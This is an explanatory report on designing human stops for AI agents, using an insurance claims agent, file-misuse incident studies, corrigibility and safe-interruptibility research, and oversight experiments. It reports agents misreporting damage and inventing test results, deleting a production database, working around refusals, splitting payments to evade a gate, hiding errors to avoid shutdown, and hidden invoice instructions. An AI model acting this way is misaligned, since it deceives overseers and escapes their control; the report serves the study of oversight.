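Many software developers already work with something like the poor screen. A coding agent, which writes and runs programs on the user's own computer, often shows the user the text of a command and asks for permission before running it. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from a US database of security vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm occurred in 158 of the reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

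The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output. They counted the user's review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had actions approved automatically, for example by switching on a "YOLO mode" that lets the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Some reports are in both groups.

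People write public reports when something has gone wrong, and hardly anyone reports a prompt at which they stopped a bad command, so these numbers do not give the failure rate of approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues also found failures of the model in 168 reports and of the software around it in 218, so the user was usually not the only cause. The reports do establish how approval fails. Users faced with hundreds of prompts in a session, many of them unreadable, stop reading and allow everything.

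In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt showed a chain of commands that tested whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the edit and searched the result. It could have shown the one-word change in a single line. Other commands look simpler than they are. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, permits whatever code the file contains. Such mistakes can cause lasting losses. In the incidents and exploits where the researchers could tell whether the loss was permanent, it was at least partly so in 40% of cases.

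Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes and shows the user which files the agent has modified, deleted or renamed before the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer interactions with the user than the usual prompts, and the agents succeeded as often. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads something sensitive, such as a stored key, because a read can't be undone. The claims agent could likewise prepare the transfer and the letter and show the officer both in their final form, instead of asking for permission to "execute settlement".

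### What overseers ask to see

In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, twelve experienced graders, in groups of three, oversaw an AI that marked student tests. They had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, just under 15 seconds for each. Most began by re-marking every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's, but soon found they could not finish that way. They then looked for a smaller set worth checking, such as tests with no points or full points, unusual answers, and students whom the AI might have failed by mistake.

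When the groups designed a better screen, they asked for the AI's confidence and accuracy, explanations of its marks, highlighting of the passages that decided a mark, and filters to sort the answers. They also wanted to know exactly what their own job was. One participant said the layout of the answers made them fall back into old grading habits. Two groups deliberately left out a button to accept or reject each test and gave the user only a button to finish the task.

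The twelve participants were aged 20 to 32 and had almost no experience of AI grading. The workshops recorded which features they wanted but did not test whether those features helped them find errors. One participant wanted to start with the answers on which the AI had the lowest confidence, which is sensible if those are the answers it gets wrong but could backfire if they are not. A claims officer who checked payments in the same order would reach the double-counted invoice last, if at all, because its confidence score was 97%.

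### When explanations help

Many people want explanations, as the graders did, but an explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

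The likely reason is that readers can check a source or a contradiction, whereas a fluent explanation alone mostly encourages them to agree. If the claims agent writes that it has "assessed all invoices against the damage and applied the policy excess", the officer still can't tell whether the sum should be £750 or £540, and may feel reassured. If the agent instead explains the figure by showing the calculation with a link to each invoice, the officer can find the mistake by checking it against the documents, which is faster than redoing the whole assessment. The experiment used quiz-like questions, so its result may not fully apply to trained officers who handle claims all day, but an insurer has little reason to assume that they are immune.

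An agent's account of what it has already done needs even more caution. Among the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that showed how the agent reacted to the damage, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and made false statements, such as inventing test results, in 11%. Just after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. The "done so far" line on the officer's screen should therefore come from the bank's and the insurer's own records.

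Accurate records of effects can also help the agent. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see YoloFS's records detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and only the user's final review could still stop them. The researchers did not test how many of those three cases a human would have caught.

### The switches in the Boeing 737 MAX

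Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show what can happen when people have the power to stop an automatic action but not the information they need to use it. The plane's MCAS software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that the pilots had two cutout switches that stopped the motors from moving the stabiliser, which effectively disabled MCAS. The crew could therefore halt this one automated step while the flight continued.

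The Boeing 737 MAX manuals did not tell pilots that the MCAS software existed. Hours after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to the software from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed, according to the congressional report that AirInsight quotes. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 the same happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

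The pilots saw the nose drop repeatedly while several alarms sounded at once. They had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, which included using the switches, but Indonesian investigators found that nothing in the cockpit directly linked what was happening to that procedure. According to The Independent, the investigators also concluded that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training made the problem hard to diagnose.

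The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the day before the crash. That crew did not know about MCAS either, but a third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, helped them. They set the switches to cutout and flew on, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. A crew could therefore find the switches and use them successfully without the manual, though it may have mattered that one of the three did not have to fly the aircraft. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but only for a short time, so the case does not prove that a better manual alone would have prevented both crashes.

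Crews also had little time to respond. Fortune (2020) reports that Boeing and the regulators had approved the design assuming that crews could recognise and override a malfunction within a few seconds. Federal guidelines assumed four seconds. According to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator, and Boeing did not share that result with the FAA. An organisation that relies on a person to stop a step should measure how long people take to do so, preferably in tests where they do not know which fault is coming.

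### Minutes and seconds per case

A reviewer who handles 240 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of two minutes for each, without breaks. If a person has to approve every action of an agent that takes 600 actions an hour, they have six seconds per action. That might be enough time to notice that a payment is going to the wrong country, but not to open two invoices.

The officer does not have to look at every action, though, because most of the claims agent's work is reading, looking things up and calculating. If only one action in 20 is a step, the 600 actions in an hour include 30 steps, and the officer again has two minutes for each.

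The insurer's 1,000 claims a day would still be too many for one officer. Reviewing all the payments at two minutes each takes more than 33 hours, or the full working day of at least four officers. If a proper check takes six minutes, the insurer needs more than twelve. What happens when it employs only one depends on how it has designed the stop:

- With an approval gate, the officer clears 240 payments and leaves 760 waiting at the end of the day, which is 25 hours of further reading. The next day adds another 760.
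- With an interrupt and a two-hour window, no queue remains, because payments go out unread. If 125 payments arrive each hour and the officer reads 30 in the order of arrival, a payment that arrives 40 minutes into the day already leaves before the officer gets to it.

The gate at least makes the shortage visible, because customers complain and managers see the backlog. Managers may then press the officer to work faster, and the officer can always clear the backlog by approving payments without reading them. With the interrupt, an insurer could employ one officer for years without noticing that most payments go out unreviewed, unless it records which ones the officer opened.

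*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases for the US health insurer Cigna. The company tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on each case. In one file, a nurse had entered the mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day noticed and corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a refusal. She says that her bosses did not want to hear about such errors, told her to work faster and placed her on a performance improvement plan.

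### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Another of Cigna's processes left its doctors far less time. In March 2023, ProPublica published an investigation of it with The Capitol Forum, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. The process, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they match, the software approves payment. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, for refusal. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed the refusals in batches without seeing patient records, and one former doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

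At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours, enough to occupy about 30 doctors full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and would not be efficient. Most of the tests cost a few hundred dollars, and so did processing a refusal the traditional way. Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to. One patient appealed the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary seven months after it was done.

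Cigna called the coverage a distortion. It said PxDx is simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms or AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It also said that 94% of the claims PxDx checks are paid automatically, and that medical directors review those whose codes do not match. Patients have already been treated when their claims are checked, and doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a different diagnosis code. But Cigna's reply included no other figure for the time medical directors spend on a claim, and the share of claims paid automatically does not show how carefully they examine the rest.

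Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they used the PxDx algorithm themselves. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed and held that the plan's wording cannot be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

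In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue but dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits. It also excluded three of the six plaintiffs from the surviving claims, because Cigna had presented evidence that it had not used PxDx on their bills and they had offered no evidence to the contrary. At that stage the judge had to take the remaining plaintiffs' allegations as true, so he did not decide whether the doctors had skipped the files. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

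One of the three named plaintiffs left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two. Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients. The last brief on that question would be due in March 2027. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

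## What happens inside the process when a step is stopped

A halt works only if the rest of the software acts on it, and its effect on the customer depends on what the agent has already done.

### From proposal to record

Take the £750 payment on claim 20417 again, where the agent has counted one invoice twice and the insurer owes only £540. A stop passes through seven stages:

1. The agent proposes the payment by writing an instruction with an amount, an account and a time. It has no direct access to the bank.
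2. A separate program holds the instruction and works out whether a person should see it.
3. The officer's screen shows the payment, what it rests on and what a stop would cause.
4. The officer approves the payment, halts it or overrides it with £540.
5. The payment service enforces the decision and sends nothing that the officer has halted.
6. The software records who decided, when and why, and what the screen showed.
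7. The software informs the steps that depend on the payment, such as the decision letter and the closing of the file.

The officer can't review every instruction, so the program that holds them needs rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that first blocks whatever a "deny" rule forbids, then releases whatever an "allow" rule permits, and sends the rest to a person. The insurer could block payments to accounts with a record of fraud, release those under £50 and show the officer the rest. Under these rules the officer cannot stop a £45 payment, so whoever writes the rules decides which payments the officer has the authority to stop.

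Enforcement can fail even when the button works. An approval must apply to one exact instruction and lapse if the agent later changes the amount or the account. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a software practitioner who had approved an action expecting one thing and then saw the agent do another. If the officer presses "Hold" a second after the money has left, the screen must show "too late", because an officer who reads "held" will not try to get the money back.

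### When nobody answers

If the officer does not respond, an approval gate holds the payment, while an interrupt lets it go ahead. The same happens if the connection between the officer's screen and the payment service breaks, because neither an approval nor a hold can reach the service.

Neither default is safer for every step. A gate holds back a mistaken £750 payment, but it can also leave a family without money for a hotel after a house fire. An insurer might therefore use a gate for refusals and large payments, and an interrupt for small, urgent payments.

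The insurer might also put a time limit on the gate so that no claim waits forever. If the payment goes out after 48 hours without an answer from the officer, the gate is in effect an interrupt with a 48-hour window. If the system instead refuses the claim, no person has made that decision, and it could count as a solely automated decision under data protection law. Passing the claim to the officer's deputy avoids both results, as long as the deputy is at work.

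The record should also distinguish an officer's approval from a lack of response. If the software writes "approved" when the time to respond runs out, nobody can find out later whether an officer looked at the payment.

### Stopping halfway

Some steps are safe to block or to finish, but not to stop partway through. After writing off a car, for example, the agent might end the cover on the old car and then start it on the replacement. An officer who stops the process between these two actions leaves the customer driving without insurance.

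Database engineers handle this problem by grouping actions into a transaction, which either completes in full or changes nothing. That works for entries in the insurer's own records, but not for letters and bank transfers, which the database cannot reverse. For these, engineers use compensating actions, which counteract an earlier step without erasing it. A second letter can correct the first, but the customer has still read the first. Huang and Zhou connect this method, known in distributed computing as the saga pattern, with AI agents that plan a task and then carry out its parts. Each part needs a compensating action, and the planner tracks the whole task.

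Now suppose the agent sends the decision letter first. At ten o'clock the customer reads that £750 will arrive that afternoon. At one o'clock the officer notices the duplicate invoice and halts the payment. The money is safe, but the customer may already have told the garage to go ahead because of the letter. The claim is still recorded as "settled", so the agent may close the file, and if the customer asks where the money is, it may answer that the payment is on its way.

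If the officer does nothing more, the customer waits for £540 that nobody disputes. The officer would do better to override the amount and send £540 the same afternoon with a letter explaining the £210 difference. The software should change the record to "payment corrected" before the agent does anything else on the claim. Whether the insurer has to honour the first letter is a legal question, and the officer may need to ask someone before sending the second. A gate should generally come before the first action that nobody can fully undo. The insurer could have avoided most of this by putting the letter after the payment, since one halt would then have stopped both.

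Restarting can also cause a duplicate payment. If someone pauses the agent after the bank sends £540 but before the confirmation arrives, the agent finds no confirmation when it restarts and pays again. Engineers prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and having the payment service reject any reference it has already used. An override can defeat this protection if the replacement payment of £540 goes out under a new reference while the original £750 payment is still in the queue. The customer would then receive £1,290. The software therefore has to cancel the old instruction and create the new one in a single operation.

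Physical processes can be dangerous to stop halfway. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an AI system that receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. Letting go of its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but if it first has to take down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. The designers have to choose a safe state for each stage of the work, much as the German law on driverless vehicles requires a vehicle to look for the safest place to stop. The claims agent also needs a safe state, which for a halted payment means that the money is in the insurer's account, the customer knows about the delay, and no other step proceeds as if the payment had gone out.

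### Stops in current agent software

Most current agent software lets a person stop individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and 26 security add-ons, as of April 2026. Of the 21 systems, 15 had runtime approval, in which the agent pauses until a person decides. The programming framework LangChain calls its version of this approval gate `interrupt()`.

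The systems differ in what they ask the person to decide:

| The person approves | Example in the survey | Equivalent for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Claude Code asks before running a command | Pay £750 on claim 20417 |
| A finished change | Devin presents its code changes for review | Send this letter, shown in full |
| A plan | Devin presents a plan before it starts | Check the cover, value the repair, then pay |
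| A wider permission | Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox, a closed-off work area | Pay up to £5,000 instead of £1,000 |

An officer who approves the plan agrees to a payment before anyone knows its amount, so the plan needs a second gate at the payment, just as Devin has a second checkpoint for the finished code. An officer who approves a wider permission would allow every later payment up to £5,000, including those on other claims, which is closer to system-level oversight than to authority over one step.

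Systems also differ in the choices they give the person. Some offer only "allow" and "deny". LangChain lets the person approve, edit or reject an action, and editing amounts to an override. The edit option is valuable to the claims officer because a rejection would stop the £540 that the insurer owes along with the £210 that it doesn't.

The most common design in the survey adds an option to remember the answer, such as "always allow", so one click approves future actions that the person has not seen. Wang and colleagues found that these permissions usually only grow during a session, and that only two systems, OpenClaw and the administrator settings of Cursor, let people narrow them. They link this kind of growth to a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. The agent had permission to change live data during a development task.

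Other systems interrupt people less by asking for approval only when an action would leave the sandbox. Anthropic reports that this cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The claims agent could similarly draft letters and calculate amounts freely, stopping for approval only before something is sent outside the insurer.

Wang and colleagues also found that five of the 14 sets of rules in production relied on the model to obey an instruction in its text input. Such a rule can fail if the agent reads a document, such as an invoice, that contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rule. A payment service that checks for the officer's approval does not read the invoice, so the hidden text cannot affect it. The survey relied on public documentation, so it may have missed safeguards that some makers do not describe.

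### Refusing an action and ruling out an approach

After a refusal, an agent usually looks for another way to finish its task. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. One interviewee was using Codex to fix a program, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee concluded that it had found a way around the refusals.

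Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent that continues after a refusal has not necessarily broken a rule. It may have found a permissible alternative, which is often what the user wants. The interviewee could not tell which had happened. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that software let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole way of reaching the goal. A user who forbids an agent to read a password file may accept a solution that needs no password, or may want the agent to avoid anything that requires one.

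The claims officer's refusal of £750 is just as ambiguous. The agent could respond in several ways:

- It could recalculate the claim and propose £540, which the officer would welcome.
- It could propose £540 now and another £210 tomorrow as a "goodwill payment", which repeats the mistake under a new name.
- It could split the £750 into payments too small to reach the officer, which defeats the gate.

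A "Reject" button alone does not let the officer choose between refusing only this payment, refusing any payment based on the second copy of invoice 118, and taking the whole claim away from the agent. The officer needs a way to do each. The payment service can easily enforce a ban on the whole claim by blocking the claim number. A ban on paying the duplicate invoice is harder to enforce, because the service would have to recognise that the "goodwill payment" is a payment for that invoice.

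The case of the refused requests comes from one person's memory, so it shows the problem can occur but not how often. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during a task, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. The respondents volunteered, many through online communities, and may have stronger views than other practitioners.

In September 2026 Microsoft published draft rules for its own models that address such workarounds. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Under these rules, the claims agent would have to report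 the claim as unfinished if it could find no permitted way to settle it. It could still propose £540 through the normal gate.

Microsoft has not yet used Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in training. It has opened the draft to public consultation and intends it to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would need information about what the officer had ruled out. If the software records only that someone rejected £750, the model might not identify a "goodwill payment" of £210 as a workaround.

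### Why an agent might resist a stop

A code of conduct can require a model to accept being stopped, but an agent pursuing a goal may score better if it avoids the stop. Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite default incentives to resist. Such a system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure any agents it creates are corrigible too.

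Researchers have studied a simple case in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent gets one score for normal work and another for shutting down once somebody presses the button, and it chooses whatever gives the highest expected total. Suppose an agent that processes claims scores 100 for a normal day and 20 for shutting down. If it reports an error, there is a 10% chance that a manager presses the button, so its expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. If it hides the error, it loses 5 points but nobody presses the button, so it scores 95, which is better than reporting.

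Raising the reward for shutdown creates the opposite problem. If shutdown is worth 200 points, reporting the error gives an expected 110, but guaranteeing a shutdown gives 200. The agent might then do harm so that somebody presses the button. If both outcomes are worth 100, reporting the error gives 100 and hiding it gives 95, so the agent gains nothing from influencing the manager.

A method called utility indifference keeps the two outcomes equal as circumstances change. For each action *a*, it adds a correction to the shutdown score:

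*f(a)* = expected normal score if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown score if somebody does

Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this correction shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it won't accept any loss in its normal work just to make a press more or less likely. But they also find two serious faults.

The agent has no reason to pass the stop on to other programs. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it will not make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the machinery responds to the shutdown button. In the claims example, a separate payment program could keep sending money after the officer has halted the agent that started it.

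The agent may also press the button itself to avoid bad news. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. After a press, the correction gives the agent its expected score for when the button is not pressed. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected score rises to 10, although the coin's odds have not changed.

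Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no known solution met all their requirements. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that such an AI could avoid some dangerous side goals, and that the objection that it would manipulate people into shutting it down can be answered. Another line of work, the off-switch game, gives the agent a reason to accept a stop by making it uncertain about what people want.

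These proofs concern agents that maximise an explicit score, so they do not directly predict how a claims agent built on a language model will behave. They are still useful for deciding what to test, such as whether the agent hides errors when it expects a halt. Halting one payment also differs from shutting down the agent, because the agent keeps running and can try again.

### How interruptions distort learning

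An agent can learn to avoid stops without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it often rains, and on half of the robot's trips outside, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore travel time, a trip earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. By protecting the robot from the rain, the person has accidentally taught it to avoid the more important job.

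A claims agent that learns from its results could learn to avoid review. If an officer reviews every payment above £1,000 and halts many of them, and the agent is rewarded only for completed claims, it may learn to settle larger claims for £990. Customers would receive too little, and the officer would see fewer of the claims that need attention.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own actions, after which it carries on, which resembles an override of one step more than a shutdown. Whether the agent learns the wrong lesson depends on how it estimates the value of an action. They compare two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward:

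- Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the value of the *best* action available next.
- Sarsa adds the immediate reward to the value of the action that the agent *actually takes* next.

Q-learning and Sarsa both add the reward to a discounted estimate of later value, then move their old estimate a little toward the sum. When a person forces the agent to take a poor action, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action available, while Sarsa uses the value of the forced action and therefore gives a lower value to the action that led there.

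Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a small example in which each reward counts half as much as the one before. A cautious action gives a reward of 0.9 every time, for a total of 1.8. A better action gives 1 every time, for a total of 2, but leads to a state where a person may force the agent to take a step with no reward. If that happens at least half the time, the better action's total is at most 1.75. Sarsa then settles on the cautious action, while Q-learning eventually finds the better one. A small change fixes Sarsa so that, when a person interrupts, the agent updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

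The result for Q-learning holds only in the limit of unlimited learning, and interruptions can still distort the agent's choices before then. It also requires a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and continues to try every action. This last condition conflicts with a fully reliable stop, because if a stop always works in a certain situation, the agent may never find out what would have happened otherwise. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the stop fail sometimes and bring its reliability towards 100% as learning continues. An insurer could hardly accept a "Hold" button that sometimes fails to block a payment. It could train the agent in a simulation, where a failed stop pays out no real money, but it would lose the guarantee if the agent kept learning from live claims.

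Orseau and Armstrong did not establish whether every learning method can be repaired as easily as Sarsa. They leave open the case of policy search, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers often use policy search methods to train language models. Even if the claims agent does not learn while it works, the insurer may later use its records to train a new version. Counting halted claims as failures would penalise the agent for being reviewed, even when the payment was right. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted cases can also introduce a bias. The insurer could instead train on the settlement that the officer finally approved.

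Orseau and Armstrong also leave open how to handle interruptions that the agent can foresee, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every night. The agent should prepare for the stop, for instance by not starting a transfer of cover at 1:59, but it should not try to avoid the stop. They suspect that this may need a completely different solution.

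## How often people catch a bad step

A claims officer with a working hold button and a clear screen still prevents harm only by stopping the right payments. Two rates measure how well a reviewer does this. The catch rate is the share of bad steps the reviewer stops, and the false-stop rate is the share of good steps stopped.

### Why an override rate shows neither

Suppose two officers each review 1,000 payments, ten of which are wrong, and each stops ten, so the software would report an override rate of 1% for both. One stops eight wrong payments and two correct ones, which gives a catch rate of 80% and a false-stop rate of 0.2%. The other stops one wrong payment and nine correct ones, which gives a catch rate of 10% and a false-stop rate of 0.9%.

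If *b* is the share of steps that are bad, then

override rate = *b* × catch rate + (1 − *b*) × false-stop rate

A company usually knows only the override rate, because its software counts overrides automatically. To find the other two rates, somebody has to work out which steps were bad, including those that nobody stopped. The 0.58% override rate at Poland's employment offices therefore does not show whether the advisers were missing errors.

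A catch rate also means little by itself, since an officer who stops every payment catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, warns that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It uses signal detection theory to separate how well someone can tell bad from good from how readily they object. With *H* for the catch rate and *F* for the false-stop rate, the two quantities are:

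- sensitivity: *d′* = *z(H)* − *z(F)*
- criterion: *c* = −½ [*z(H)* + *z(F)*]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(80%) is about 0.84. A person with a higher criterion needs more convincing before they object.

A suspicious officer who stops 80% of wrong payments and 20% of correct ones has a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a criterion of 0. A reluctant officer who stops 50% and 5% has a sensitivity of about 1.6 and a criterion of about 0.8. The two are almost equally good at telling wrong payments from correct ones, but their results differ. If 10 of 1,000 payments are wrong, the suspicious officer catches eight of them and delays 198 correct payments, while the reluctant officer catches five and delays about 50. A manager could probably turn one officer into the other with a memo asking for more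 caution. Raising sensitivity is harder because it would take better information, more skill or more time.

Both rates also depend on agreement about what counts as a bad step. An insurer clearly should not pay the same invoice twice, but unfairness is harder to agree on. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an overseer at a company that uses a hiring system is bound by the developer's interpretation of fairness. Without an agreed right answer, it is difficult to prove that automation bias caused a reviewer's error, and the paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

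### Approving an AI agent's actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants, all US residents who did not work in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's goals required 11, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages nobody had asked it to read.

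One group approved or denied every action. For another, a language model sorted the actions beforehand, letting some through and passing the rest to the participant. The last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
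|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who approved every action also stopped 5.9% of the required ones, and those with automated review stopped 3.1%. The lower figure somewhat understates how readily the second group stopped required actions, because the model passed them only three of the eleven. They stopped about 11% of the required actions they saw.

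The model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the 53.9% measures their decisions, not the model's. Seven of the ten prompts they saw were for actions they had not requested, yet they approved almost half of those. Participants did not catch more overreach actions when the prompts were fewer and better chosen.

The standing rules did worse mainly because participants still had to make most decisions during the day. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw (67%), compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take the action, but in 24 of those the same person approved it when asked.

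Yan cannot say why people with rules approved more. Those who chose "never" for a category did not see its prompts, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive from the start. Having written rules may also have made people feel protected. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how often they stopped a step.

Participants may not have considered some of the actions they missed to be mistakes. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not call for but many travellers would welcome. Without that one action, their catch rate rises from 60% to 68%. The simulation lasted about 11 minutes and did not put participants' own money at risk. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar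 without them. The difference between standing rules and approval of every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between standing rules and automated review did not.

A much larger test in the same month, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), found a far lower catch rate. In that test, 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People stopped six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding a person behind the check would have raised the total to 89.6%.

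Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and gave no false-stop rate for the testers. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a file. Among other differences between the two experiments, 39% of the actions in Yan's simulation were bad and participants read plain descriptions of them, while Anthropic's testers met one bad command among many routine ones. If one payment in a hundred is wrong, the claims officer's position is closer to that of the testers.

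### Discriminatory recommendations in hiring and lending

Professionals might do better than paid testers, particularly if they know what to look for. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined this in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

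One group of 460 participants decided without AI. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI, but did not follow either very closely. Even when the grades were two points apart, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. The recommendations still changed the results. The professionals favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

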